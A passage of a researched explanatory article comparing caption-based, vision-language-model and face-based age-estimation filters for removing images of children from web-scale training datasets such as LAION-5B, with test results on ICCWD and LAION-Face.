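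Schuhmann acknowledges that this part of the process removed many harmless pairs, but considers that acceptable because the web offered a vast supply of others. This argument is fair for developers who are still collecting data, but weaker for those with a fixed dataset, who can't replace what a crude filter removes.

The filters did not keep all abuse material out of LAION-5B. After Thiel's report of December 2023, LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it found 2,236 links to suspected CSAM by matching hashes against lists from child-protection organisations and Thiel. Many of those links were probably dead by then.

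It then ran a broader filter that again combined text and image. This removed a pair if its caption matched a keyword list based on recommendations from major child-protection organisations and its automatic score for the probability of unsafe content was above 0.95. Together, these steps removed 65 million of the 5.8 billion pairs, or about 1.1%. LAION chose the threshold because most of the known abuse images scored above 0.99. However, Thiel had supplied separate hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95, which the broader filter would have missed regardless of their captions.

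The many harmless pairs among the 65 million were useful because they hid the few links that led to suspected abuse material. Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new version and delete the difference without learning which links those were. LAION nevertheless concluded that current filters "alone are not reliable enough" to keep such material out of a web-scale dataset, and advised other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

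## Asking a language model to judge the caption

Unlike a word list, a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, can interpret all the words of a caption together, as in "happy family on the beach". It also uses what it learned in training, such as the usual age of a high-school student. However, it receives only the caption, not the picture.

The developer writes one instruction and sends it to the model with each caption in the dataset, one caption at a time. The model replies "yes" or "no", and a "yes" flags the image. Because the model receives each caption separately, it can't use context from other captions, such as signs that the previous ten pictures came from the same birthday party.

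Kireev and colleagues ran this procedure on ICCWD with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Creţu and colleagues then wrote two more instructions for the same model. They chose it because it needed less computing power than the other leading models of the time, so it may not have been the best model available for judging captions.

### Three instructions

The instruction from Kireev and colleagues asks: "Does this caption refer to a child?" The second instruction asks "whether it's more likely than not that the image contains a child". It also defines a child as a person under 18 and adds that the child can be real or fictional. The third is the same as the second, except that the model has to explain its reasoning before it answers. On ICCWD, they scored as follows:

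| Instruction | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the caption refer to a child? | 45.9% | 3.3% | 74.0% |
| Does the image probably contain a child? | 58.6% | 6.2% | 65.6% |
| The same, with reasons first | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |

The question "Does this caption refer to a child?" is about the caption's wording. Taken literally, "happy family on the beach" refers to a family, so "no" is a defensible answer. Kireev and colleagues think the model answers "no" whenever a caption doesn't mention children explicitly, which would explain the low false-positive rate. If the question is instead about the image, the caption serves as evidence of what the image shows, and the answer depends more on how often images with similar captions include a child than on whether the word "child" appears.

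In ICCWD, the language model finds about 210 more of the 1,675 child images with the second instruction than with the first, but it also wrongly flags about 240 more images. Nearly half of the extra flags are therefore correct, compared with three in ten when the word list grows from 211 to 556 terms.

Creţu and colleagues changed the question and added the definition at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. The new wording is also much closer to the rules that the human annotators followed, which counted a person as a child if they were more likely than not under 18, and included drawings. Some of the gain may come from asking the model and the annotators the same question. The definition alone is probably not responsible, because a model that looks at the image found fewer children when the researchers added the definition to its question.

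"More likely than not" also sets a threshold of 50%, which makes sense if a missed child and a wrongly deleted landscape are equally bad. Many developers would disagree. Suppose missing one child image is as bad as losing k harmless images, and p is the probability that the image contains a child. Flagging is then worthwhile when p × k is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + k)

For k = 9, the threshold is 10%. A caption about a crowd at a summer festival might pass that threshold but be well below 50%. A developer could specify a lower threshold in the instruction, or use the probability the model assigns to "yes" before it picks a word. Creţu and colleagues used only the yes-or-no answers, so each of their instructions gives a single pair of scores rather than a range to choose from.

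### How much better than a word list?

On ICCWD, the second instruction finds slightly more children than the 556-term list with substring matching (58.6% against 57.0%). It wrongly flags a quarter as many images, about 510 instead of 2,040. The real advantage is probably larger, because many of the list's hits seem to be accidental matches, such as "tad" in "stadium".

Whole-word matching comes closer to the language model's performance. With the long list, it finds 46.0% of the child images at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. With the first instruction, the language model finds the same share with half the false positives. With the second, it has about the same false-positive rate as the list but finds about 210 more images of children.

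The gap is wider on the LAION-Face sample. Whole-word matching finds 32.5% of the child images, while DeepSeek-V3 with the second instruction finds 57.0%, less than two points below its ICCWD score. Messy captions seem to hurt a filter that relies on exact words much more than one that can use a name, an event or an incomplete sentence.

A language model may also handle captions in other languages better than keyword matching, since it doesn't need a new keyword list for each language, but these tests used only English. The main drawback is speed, as DeepSeek-V3 takes several seconds per caption.

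### Reasons before the answer

Asking the model for reasons made almost no difference on ICCWD, with about three more child images found and 25 fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, it raised the detection rate from 57.0% to 67.5%, so the model found about 25 more of the 237 child images. The model judged the same captions under both instructions, so an easier sample can't explain the gain.

Asking for reasons raised the false-positive rate by at most about two percentage points, so a large increase in false alarms doesn't explain its effect either. The rate with reasons was 7.0%. Without reasons it was between 4.9% and 8.6%, judging by the scores of combined filters that flag an image if either DeepSeek-V3 or an image-based detector does.

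Reasons help with only one set of captions because the other, CC3M's cleaned captions, has no names or dates and so gives the model little to reason about. A language model produces its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. If the reply has to begin with "yes" or "no", the model can't write out intermediate steps before answering. If reasons come first, it can write that the caption names a certain actress, that she was born in 1994 and that the film came out in 2005, and then use those steps to reach its answer.

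That explanation fits the numbers but is still a guess. It could be tested by replacing the names in the LAION-Face captions with general words and checking whether the gain disappears. Only Creţu and colleagues could run this test on the same images, because they kept the labels private.

Reasoning can also make a filter miss more when false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied two other yes-or-no tasks: whether a text is safe, and whether an answer is faithful to its source. They used the model's probability for each label as a score, so they could adjust how strict the filter was. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe texts, a classifier trained for the task caught 40.0% of the unsafe ones without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

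Reasoning pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, including those for wrong answers. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When wrong answers have probabilities as extreme as those of correct answers, raising the threshold no longer separates them.

Chegini and colleagues did not test captions, so their figures don't apply directly, but their result matters for developers who can discard very little data. At a false-positive rate of 6% or 7%, asking for reasons did little or no harm in the caption tests and may have helped a lot. A developer who can lose no more than 1% of the harmless images should also test the model without reasons, or combine the scores from both versions, which worked well in Chegini and colleagues' study. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for reading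 the probabilities, and caught nothing on several of the test sets at the 1% limit.

### Missed children and false alarms

Kireev and colleagues looked through the mistakes DeepSeek-V3 made with the first instruction. Some of the captions it missed point quite clearly to young people. One is "group of high school students standing by locker", another is about students sharing their happiness with a teacher, and a third describes "boys and a girl" rolling a giant snowball.

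The two captions about students require the small inference that people at school are usually under 18. Asking whether the caption "refers to a child" does little to prompt that inference. The second instruction gives the age limit, so it should do better, at least with the high-school students. Whole-word matching also misses both captions, because "student" is not on any of the three lists.

The model's miss on the snowball caption is harder to explain, because the caption contains "boys" and "girl" and even the 211-term list catches it. So a language model can find more children overall and still miss some that a crude filter finds. Chance may play a part, since the researchers used the model's default settings and language models normally choose their words with some randomness. A second run might give a different answer.

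The published false alarms are the "baby bump", "loft with twins" and "every kid should see" captions, which whole-word matching also wrongly flags. Kireev and colleagues suspect that words associated with children trigger these errors, as they do in a keyword filter. But the wording of the question is also partly at fault, because only the loft caption is a plain misreading. "Every kid" does refer to children, and a baby bump arguably refers to one who isn't born yet, so "yes" is a reasonable answer to the question in both cases, though useless for filtering.

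Asking about the image almost doubled the false-positive rate, from 3.3% to 6.2%. The new wording should have prevented some of the errors above, so it must have caused more false positives than it removed. Many of the new ones probably come from captions about families, classes and students where everyone in the picture was an adult. Even a model that understood captions better would make some of these errors. If 70% of the pictures captioned "happy family on the beach" include a child, the model should flag all of them under the 50% rule, and will be wrong about 30% of them.

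### Captions that give no clue

The model misses other images because nothing in their captions, such as those about the humpback whale, the athletes at the national trials and the actor at a premiere, suggests a child. Kireev and colleagues conclude that captions alone can't identify all images of minors, even in a collection as carefully curated as CC3M.

This puts a ceiling on any filter that reads only text. Let s be the share of child images whose captions give no clue, so that the caption would suit a picture without a child just as well. The model can only guess at these, and it will flag some share g of them whether or not there is a child. Even if it judges every other caption perfectly,

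highest possible detection rate = (1 − s) + s × g

If 30% of the child images have captions that give no clue that a child is pictured (s = 30%), a model that flags only captions with a clue can find at most 70% of the child images. To reach 85%, it would also have to flag half of the child images whose captions give no clue. It could only pick these at random, so it would also flag about half of the harmless images with such captions, and most harmless images probably have them.

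The misses give a rough upper limit on s, the share of child images whose captions contain no clue that they show a child. When asked to give its reasons before its answer, DeepSeek-V3 missed 41% of the child images in ICCWD and 32.5% of those in the LAION-Face sample. Some of those captions did contain a clue, so s is probably smaller, although a few correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would make it slightly larger. How many child images a model can detect from captions also depends on what it knows. The name "Emma Smith" gives no clue that an unknown six-year-old is a child, but the name of a famous child actor and the title of a film may be enough.

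Captions leave children out because people don't bother to write what a viewer can already see. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are standing behind the field. The researchers searched the English part of LAION-5B for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe where one thing is in relation to another, and 1.7% give a count.

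They did not look for mentions of children, which are surely more common, since a child is often the main subject of a photo. But people have the same habit when they caption pictures of children. A mother who posts a picture of her daughter may well write only "first day at the lake!" Collecting more captions doesn't help, because other people write in the same way. Telling caption writers what to include did help, and more detailed instructions produced two to three times as many counts and descriptions of position for the same set of pictures.

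### Machine-written captions and newer models

Some dataset builders now replace web captions with captions that a model generates from the image. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) did this in *MONET* for a collection of 103.8 million images because the original alt text was short and noisy. They used four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. One wrote short captions, and the other three wrote long, detailed descriptions. If such a description mentions "a small boy near the water", a language model or even a word list can flag the image as showing a child.

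Machine-written captions can help a language model find more images of children, but only because another model has already processed the picture. The text filter is limited by that model's omissions and errors, such as leaving out a child in the background or describing a 16-year-old as a "young woman". Kamath and colleagues found that machine-written captions leave things out too. Still, if the captions already exist, checking them takes little extra computation.

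A developer who hasn't yet rewritten the captions can ask a vision-language model directly whether an image shows children. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Pristine Models* with Conceptual 12M, the larger successor to CC3M. They gave a model each image and a machine-written caption and had it tag eleven kinds of content, including "Children / infants". They aimed to confine what an image generator learns about such content to a part that developers can remove after training.

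Language models have improved a lot since DeepSeek-V3, so its scores probably understate what a text-only filter can do today. Searches turned up no test of a 2025 or 2026 model on this task, or on a similar one with captions, though one may exist. Chegini and colleagues included reasoning models from 2025, but only for judging safety and faithfulness.

A newer model would probably avoid mistakes like the snowball and the loft, and it might recognise more of the names in LAION-Face. It has less to gain on ICCWD, because the captions there no longer contain names. This would be easy to test, since the captions and labels are public and Kireev and colleagues paid DeepSeek only 12 cents to judge all 10,000 captions.

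## Asking a vision-language model about the image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written question, and answers in text. The developer asks it a question such as "Does this image contain a child?" about every image in the dataset, and removes the image if the answer is "yes". Because the model works from the image itself, it can detect a child whom the caption never mentions, which a caption filter can do only by chance.

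Face-based age estimators, the older way to find children in pictures, detect each face and predict the person's age. Creţu and colleagues compared them with a VLM on their two labelled sets. The VLM found far more children in ICCWD, but an age estimator did slightly better on LAION-Face, where every picture shows a clear face.

### How LLaVA turns a picture into an answer

The VLM in these tests is LLaVA, an open model first released in 2023. It consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

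The encoder, which comes from CLIP, shrinks the picture to a few hundred pixels across, divides it into a grid of small squares, and computes a long list of numbers for each square. The numbers also depend on the rest of the picture, so a patch of striped cloth beside a small hand gets different numbers from the same cloth on a sofa. The connector then converts each list into the form in which the language model receives words. In the original LLaVA this is a single multiplication:

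h = W × g(x)

Here x is the picture, g(x) is the encoder's output, and W is a table of numbers that LLaVA's developers set by training. The language model receives h followed by the question, then writes its answer. It processes h as though the picture were a few hundred extra words at the start of the text.

LLaVA's developers first trained its connector on images with captions, then trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about pictures. They did not train it to detect children, so it learned about them from the ordinary web images and text used to train its parts. It is convenient as a filter because a developer needs labelled pictures of children only to test it, not to train it.

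Shrinking the picture probably makes LLaVA miss some children. If the encoder reduces a picture to 336 pixels across, a child who takes up 3% of its width is about ten pixels wide, which is narrower than one square of the grid.

### LLaVA's scores on the two test sets

The table gives results for the version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial age estimator. Most of the precision figures can be calculated from the other two rates and the number of labelled images.

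| Test set | Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCWD | LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62% |
| ICCWD | LLaVA, built on Vicuna | 90.0% | 8.0% | 70% |
| ICCWD | LLaVA, also given the caption | 89.8% | 13.0% | 58% |
| ICCWD | Amazon Rekognition | 64.1% | 5.1% | 72% |
| LAION-Face | LLaVA | 80.2% | 3.0% | 78% |
| LAION-Face | LLaVA, also given the caption | 85.7% | 3.9% | 75% |
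| LAION-Face | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62% |

On ICCWD, LLaVA detects about 1,470 of the 1,675 child images. That is nearly 490 more than DeepSeek-V3 detects from the captions with its best instruction, but LLaVA also produces about 410 more false alarms. More than half of LLaVA's extra flags are therefore correct, a much higher share than among the extra flags from any of the longer word lists.

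LLaVA finds a smaller share of the children in the LAION-Face sample, and it also wrongly flags a smaller share of the images without children. Caetano and colleagues tested LLaVA on other images and found that it wrongly flagged crowded scenes and a woman holding two dolls. Such pictures are probably rarer in LAION-Face, where a face detector had to find a clear face in every image, and this would explain the drop in false positives. The reason LLaVA finds a smaller share of the children is less clear. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the margin of error is about 5 points either way. More of the children in LAION-Face may be teenagers, but the labels don't include ages.

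The overlap between ICCWD and LLaVA's training images changed detection rates by at most two or three points, so it cannot explain LLaVA's 24-point lead over Rekognition. But the effect could be as large as the differences between versions of LLaVA, so those differences are less certain.

### Changing the question, the language model or the input

Creţu and colleagues also asked LLaVA a longer question, which defined a child as a person under 18 and added that the child could be real or fictional. LLaVA found fewer children with the definition than without it, even though the definition matches the rules that the human annotators followed. One possible reason is that "child" is a common word in captions, so the model has learned to link the word directly to how children look, whereas "under 18" requires it to estimate an age.

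The choice of language model also affects accuracy. When LLaVA was built on Vicuna, a chatbot model derived from Meta's LLaMA, it found about 35 more of the child images in ICCWD and wrongly flagged about 240 fewer of the other images. The gain in detection is small and needs confirmation on other images, but the drop in false alarms is substantial. The encoder supplies the same information about the picture whichever language model receives it, so some of LLaVA's mistakes must arise after the encoding step.

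Larger models do not seem to help much. Creţu and colleagues tried versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used a 7-billion one to filter their full datasets. In tests by Caetano and colleagues, a Vicuna version with 13 billion parameters found 98.6% of the children when asked a plain question, compared with 98.3% for the 7-billion version. The larger version also had a slightly higher false-positive rate. A model with 34 billion parameters did no better than either.

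Finally, a developer can give LLaVA the caption along with the picture. Creţu and colleagues wrote two instructions for this, one telling the model that it "can" take the caption into account and one telling it that it "must". The scores in the table are from the "can" instruction.

Including the caption helped more on LAION-Face than on ICCWD. On LAION-Face, it led to a net gain of about 13 child images and 16 more false alarms, so nearly half of the added flags were correct. On ICCWD, it led to a net gain of about 32 child images and 170 more false alarms, so only about one in six added flags was correct. The names and dates that remain in LAION-Face's captions may explain this difference, as they may for DeepSeek-V3's reasons.

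When LLaVA is given the caption as well as the image, it finds about as many images of children in LAION-Face as the age estimator Rekognition does (203 against 204) and wrongly flags fewer (68 against 124). Rekognition's advantage therefore disappears once the VLM can use the text, even in a dataset where every picture has a clear face.

### A detection rate of 99.0% on Brazilian Instagram posts

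Caetano and colleagues report a much higher figure. Their best version of LLaVA found 99.0% of the images of children in the Instagram posts they had selected from #PraCegoVer, missing seven of 701.

The researchers developed the question in four steps. They first asked whether there were any children in the picture, but LLaVA replied in whole sentences that software could not easily sort into "yes" and "no", so they next asked for a one-word answer. In the third version, they added an instruction to ignore cartoons and digital illustrations, and in the fourth, they added one to ignore children who face away or whose faces are not visible. Both exclusions follow from the researchers' aim of protecting privacy, and they preserve more of the dataset. The researchers put all the conditions into one question because asking several in a row would have multiplied the computation.

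They tested the three one-word versions with eight variants of LLaVA. They ran each variant in three modes, meant for conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning, but the mode changed the detection rate by less than two points. The table gives the detailed-description results, with the detection rate first and the false-positive rate second. "LoRA" marks variants whose developers adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

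| Variant of LLaVA | Any children? | Ignoring cartoons | Also ignoring hidden faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 7 billion | 98.0% / 22.6% | 97.3% / 19.9% | 98.6% / 30.8% |
| 1.5, 7 billion, LoRA | 97.0% / 19.3% | 96.3% / 15.4% | 97.0% / 18.3% |
| 1.5, 13 billion | 98.4% / 20.8% | 98.9% / 22.3% | 98.7% / 22.6% |
| 1.5, 13 billion, LoRA | 98.3% / 22.0% | 97.3% / 16.9% | 97.6% / 14.6% |
| 1.6, Vicuna, 7 billion | 98.3% / 17.6% | 98.3% / 18.9% | 99.0% / 24.4% |
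| 1.6, Vicuna, 13 billion | 98.6% / 19.0% | 96.4% / 12.7% | 96.0% / 13.7% |
| 1.6, Mistral, 7 billion | 86.6% / 6.5% | 39.8% / 44.8% | 16.5% / 61.5% |
| 1.6, Hermes-Yi, 34 billion | 98.0% / 17.6% | 97.9% / 33.6% | 95.4% / 54.8% |

Five of the eight variants wrongly flagged more images with the longest question, which told them to ignore certain children, than with the plain one. These exclusions should only have changed "yes" answers to "no", so the false-positive rate should have fallen or stayed the same. The Mistral variant flagged 61.5% of the images without a child and only 16.5% of those with one, so reversing its answers would have made a better filter. It may have treated the question as being about the excluded pictures, or misinterpreted "disconsider", a rare word that the researchers used for "ignore". Anyone who rewords a question should test it on labelled images before running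 it over a dataset.

The 99.0% detection rate comes from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna variant with the longest question. It is the best of 72 combinations, all scored on the same images, and the runners-up missed only one more child, so there is little reason to think this combination is really better than they are. It also wrongly flagged 162 images. The 13-billion-parameter variant, told to ignore cartoons, wrongly flagged 82 in its best mode but missed 22 children instead of 7. Caetano and colleagues deliberately chose the highest detection rate because they consider missing a child worse than wrongly discarding an image.

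Creţu and colleagues argue that the 99.0% may overestimate what a VLM can do, because the study does not count drawings as children and its child images all have captions with certain keywords, such as "children" and "family". The images probably matter more than the wording of the question. The same variant still found 98.3% of the children in #PraCegoVer with the plain question, which excludes nothing and is almost the same as the one Creţu and colleagues asked. By comparison, LLaVA found 88% to 90% of the children in ICCWD.

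The #PraCegoVer images are easier for several reasons. Caetano and colleagues hand-picked images with identifiable children, which excluded most of the hidden faces and distant figures that make ICCWD difficult. Choosing posts by keyword probably also favoured photos with a child as the subject. The researchers used the captions and written descriptions to decide who was a child, for example when a school's advertisement showed teenagers in uniform. This should make the labels more accurate than guessing from appearance, but it also favours pictures where the setting indicates age.

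The false-positive rate of 24.4%, by contrast, is probably higher than it would be on ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately included childless images that resemble those with children. When they ran the filter on the whole collection, it flagged 41,900 of 272,245 images, or 15.4%. If it had wrongly flagged 24.4% of the images without a child, it would have flagged at least 24.4% of the collection, even if no image in it showed a child. Its false-positive rate on ordinary posts must therefore be below 15.4%.

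### The same filter on 100,000 Flickr photos

Caetano and colleagues then tested the best-performing combination on Open Images, a collection of Flickr photos that Google had labelled. They took 50,000 photos labelled with a "boy" or "girl", and 50,000 labelled with a "man" or "woman" but no child. They did not choose these photos by caption, so the objection to caption-based selection does not apply. The filter detected only 71.7% of the photos labelled as showing a child, missing about 14,150, and wrongly flagged 16.2% of the photos labelled as showing only adults.

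The researchers reviewed the errors and attributed many of them to the labels. Many people labeled "girl" were adult women, and some were labeled both "girl" and "woman". In other photos, annotators had labeled children as men or women, or had not labeled them at all, so a correct "yes" counted as a false alarm. But some of the misses were real, often because teenagers looked like adults.

The question put to LLaVA probably also caused some misses, because it excluded children whose faces weren't visible, while a boy seen from behind is still labeled "boy" in Open Images. Caetano and colleagues do not say how many errors each cause produced, so the filter's true detection rate on these photos could be a little or far above 71.7%. The ICCWD score is the better guide for a filter that has to catch every depiction of a child, because two people checked every label and used the broad definition.

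### Face-based age estimators

Creţu and colleagues used an age estimator to detect children by flagging any image in which the youngest predicted age was under 18. They did not flag images in which the software found no face.

Taking the youngest face makes sense, since one child is enough, but it means that false alarms multiply in group photos. Suppose an estimator takes 3% of adult faces for minors. In a picture of n adults, the chance that it makes this mistake at least once is

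1 − (1 − 0.03)^n

if the errors are independent. For one adult that is 3%, and for a group of twenty it is 46%.

The researchers tested six such estimators. Three came from a group in Prague, and one of those is the subject of Paplhám and Franc's *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023). The others were MiVOLO, FairFace and Amazon Rekognition. FairFace, whose makers aimed for equal accuracy across races, assigns people to age groups rather than exact ages. Creţu and colleagues counted everyone in its 10 to 19 group as a child, so the filter will flag adults of 18 and 19 even when FairFace places them correctly.

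Rekognition gives each face a range of ages, which leaves the developer to decide what "under 18" means. Suppose it estimates that someone is between 15 and 23. The lower end of the range is under 18, but the midpoint is 19. Kireev and colleagues tried both rules on ICCWD:

| Flag the image if, for any face, | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| the lower end of the range is under 18 | 64.1% | 5.1% |
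| the midpoint of the range is under 18 | 61.0% | 2.5% |

Compared with the lower-end rule, the midpoint rule misses about 50 more images of children and wrongly flags about 215 fewer of the other images. Creţu and colleagues give 64.1% as Rekognition's score on ICCWD but describe the midpoint rule. Kireev and colleagues measured both rules on the same 10,000 images, and their results show that the 64.1% almost certainly came from the lower-end rule. The rule behind the 86.1% on LAION-Face is less clear. The false-positive rate of 7.1% suggests the lower-end rule, but the difference in images could also explain it. Whichever rule was used, Rekognition's detection rate for children is over 20 percentage points higher on LAION-Face than on ICCWD.

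Much of this gap arises because Rekognition found no face in 15.5% of the child images in ICCWD, or about 260 pictures. In the examples that Kireev and colleagues give, the child's face is hidden, is very small, or belongs to a drawn or sculpted figure. In LAION-Face, by contrast, another face detector had already found a face in every picture.

Missing faces explain only part of Rekognition's lower score on ICCWD. It missed about 600 child images in ICCWD, but found a face in about 340 of them. In those images, it either overestimated the child's age or found only adults' faces. Among the child images in which it found a face, its detection rate is 64.1 / 84.5, or about 76%. That is still 10 points below its score on LAION-Face, so the faces in ICCWD must also be harder to judge.

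Raising the age limit, for example to flag everyone who looks under 25, catches more teenagers but does not solve the problem. Kireev and colleagues calculated the results for many such limits. To find 74.9% of the child images, Rekognition would have to flag 5.5 times as many images without a child, or about 28% of them. Its detection rate can never exceed 84.5%, because no age limit helps when an image has no face, and at that point it would wrongly flag 72.1% of the images without a child. LLaVA finds 87.9% of the child images at a false-positive rate of 10.9%, so on ICCWD no setting makes Rekognition the better choice for a developer who wants to remove most images of children.

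Caetano and colleagues had a similar experience when they looked for an alternative to LLaVA that needed less computation. In preliminary tests, an age estimator from 2018 found 85.8% of the children. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless images left unflagged, was 77.3%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless images. They judged it too unreliable, mainly because it missed too many children.

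A better age estimator might not help much either. Paplhám and Franc compared leading methods under identical conditions and found negligible differences between them. Factors such as image resolution, how much of the face is in the frame, and the amount of pretraining data mattered far more. Many web images have low resolution and show only part of the face, and someone filtering an existing dataset cannot fix that.

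Estimating age from the body as well as the face is more promising. A second version of MiVOLO takes one cropped image of the face and another of the whole person. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a camera system for spotting working children, explains that the body can still indicate age when the face is small, turned away or covered. Creţu and colleagues tested this version, flagging an image if either a face or a body seemed to belong to someone under 18. It still found fewer of the children in ICCWD than LLaVA did. On LAION-Face, no estimator found more children than Rekognition did.

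A VLM can use context as well as a person's face and body. A school uniform, a playground, a cake with six candles or the height of the adult next to someone can all suggest a child. These clues can also mislead it, as with the woman holding two dolls. An age estimator would probably have judged her by her face and not flagged the image.

### Teenagers and the average error

Most studies of age estimation report the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are wrong. *VLAgeBench* (2026) measured it for three general-purpose VLMs with no special training for the task. On FG-NET, a set of 1,002 photographs of people from infancy to age 69, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong by 3.40 years on average, GPT-4o by 3.73 and LLaMA 3.2 Vision by 4.86. On a larger and more varied set, LLaMA's error rose to 7.58 years. These models date from 2024, and current ones are probably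 more accurate.

An error of 3.4 years sounds small, and for a toddler it makes no difference, because nobody will mistake a child of two for an adult by being three years out. Near 18 it matters a great deal. If the errors followed a bell curve with an average size of 3.4 years at every age, and were as often too high as too low, a filter that flags everyone with an estimated age under 18 would give these results:

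| True age | Share flagged as a child |
|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 16 | 68% |
| 17 | 59% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 25 | 5% |

The bell curve is only an approximation. It implies that 76% of estimates are within five years of the true age, whereas 81% of Claude's were. But any estimator with errors of a few years will still find nearly all small children, miss a large share of 16- and 17-year-olds, and wrongly flag many people in their early twenties.

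Real estimators are probably worse for teenagers than the table suggests. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, which draws on earlier studies, accuracy "collapses" in adolescence, and models trained mostly on pictures of adults also estimate children's ages poorly. For this reason, researchers who work on detecting minors also report the false-adult rate, which an average error over all ages doesn't show. This rate is the share of people under an age limit, such as 16 or 18, whom the software classifies as adults.

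Asking a yes-or-no question about whether an image shows a child avoids estimating an age in years, but teenagers are still hard to identify. LLaVA missed some teenagers in both collections that Caetano and colleagues used. Neither they nor Creţu and colleagues report a separate detection rate for teenagers, so the 12% of child images that LLaVA misses in ICCWD may mostly show older children. If so, a filtered dataset would still contain many pictures of minors, even if hardly any toddlers remained.

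### Skin tone

Even less evidence exists on skin tone. Caetano and colleagues could not check their filter for bias because their datasets lacked the necessary information, and they call this a significant limitation. The ICCWD labels don't record skin tone either.

The closest published audit, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), tested three filters for explicit images on harmless pictures and found more false alarms for people with lighter skin, for younger people and for women. The results don't show whether LLaVA misses more children of one skin tone than another, but the same method would work for that question. Part of the audit used CC3M images that Garcia and colleagues had labelled, and those labels include apparent skin tone. Running LLaVA on the same images would give separate detection rates for children up to 14 with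 lighter and with darker skin, though not for older teenagers.

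## What is gained by combining image and caption detectors

Even when LLaVA gets the caption with the image, it misses about one in ten of the child images in ICCWD. Some of the missed images have captions that mention a child, so a caption-only detector could find a few more. The usual way to combine two detectors is the union rule, which flags an image if either detector flags it. Kireev and colleagues tried this with Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3, and Creţu and colleagues later tried more pairs, each with one image detector and one caption detector.

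### The union rule

Adding a detector under the union rule never removes a flag. Every child image that the first detector found stays flagged, and so does every harmless image that it flagged by mistake. The detection rate and the false-positive rate can therefore only rise or stay the same. If the two detectors find shares D₁ and D₂ of the child images, and both of them find a share D₁₂, then

combined detection rate = D₁ + D₂ − D₁₂

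The subtraction is needed because D₁ and D₂ each include the images that both detectors find. The same formula gives the combined false-positive rate from the shares of harmless images that each detector flags. At worst, the two detectors never flag the same harmless image and their false-positive rates add up, as *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes for medical tests.

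How much a second detector helps thus depends on how far its results overlap with the first's. Ideally, the two would find different children but raise the same false alarms. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the opposite. Patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and counted as positive if either result was. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. The second missed the same cancer as the first, but produced 48 new false positives among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but a second child detector that fails on the same pictures as the first could likewise add only false alarms.

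Giving a VLM the caption along with the image also combines the two sources, but it doesn't guarantee that no child is lost, because a misleading caption can turn a correct "yes" into a "no". When instructed that it "must" take the caption into account, LLaVA found 87.5% of the child images in ICCWD, compared with 87.9% from the image alone. The instruction that it "can" take the caption into account did better, and Creţu and colleagues used it in their combined filters.

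### What Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 each miss

Kireev and colleagues counted how many child images in ICCWD only one of their two detectors found. The other shares in this table follow by subtraction:

| Share of child images | DeepSeek-V3 flags the caption | DeepSeek-V3 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition flags the image | 34.7% | 29.4% | 64.1% |
| Rekognition does not | 11.2% | 24.7% | 35.9% |
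| Total | 45.9% | 54.1% | 100% |

Together, the image and caption detectors find 75.3% of the child images, at a false-positive rate of 8.2%. They find about 190 more child images than Rekognition alone and raise about 260 more false alarms, or 1.4 for each extra child image. Raising Rekognition's age limit to reach a similar detection rate would increase the false-positive rate to about 28%. Adding captions produces far fewer false alarms because they contain information that is unavailable to a face-based estimator at any setting, such as the word "boys" under a picture of children seen from behind.

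The gain is still smaller than it would be if the two detectors failed independently, in which case both would miss 19.4% of the child images (0.541 × 0.359) instead of the actual 24.7%. DeepSeek-V3 finds 54% of the child images that Rekognition finds, but only 31% of those that Rekognition misses. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a second test that tends to agree with the first is less sensitive among the patients whom the first one missed. The detectors probably miss many of the same images because a child in the background often has neither a clear face nor a mention in the caption.

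The quarter of child images that neither detector finds also includes some that one of them should have caught. In one example from Kireev and colleagues, the caption mentions a playground. In another, the child's face is visible, but Rekognition overestimated the age.

Earlier papers recommended checking both image and text before anyone tested this for detecting images of children. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) called for it after finding that the image-based "NSFW" tags in LAION-400M were unreliable. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compared LAION's image safety scores with scores for hateful or aggressive captions, found only a slight correlation, and concluded that using both filters would catch more. But a hateful caption is worth removing whatever the image shows, whereas a caption that mentions a child is only evidence about the image, and flagging it is a mistake if the image shows no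 child.

### What caption detectors add to LLaVA

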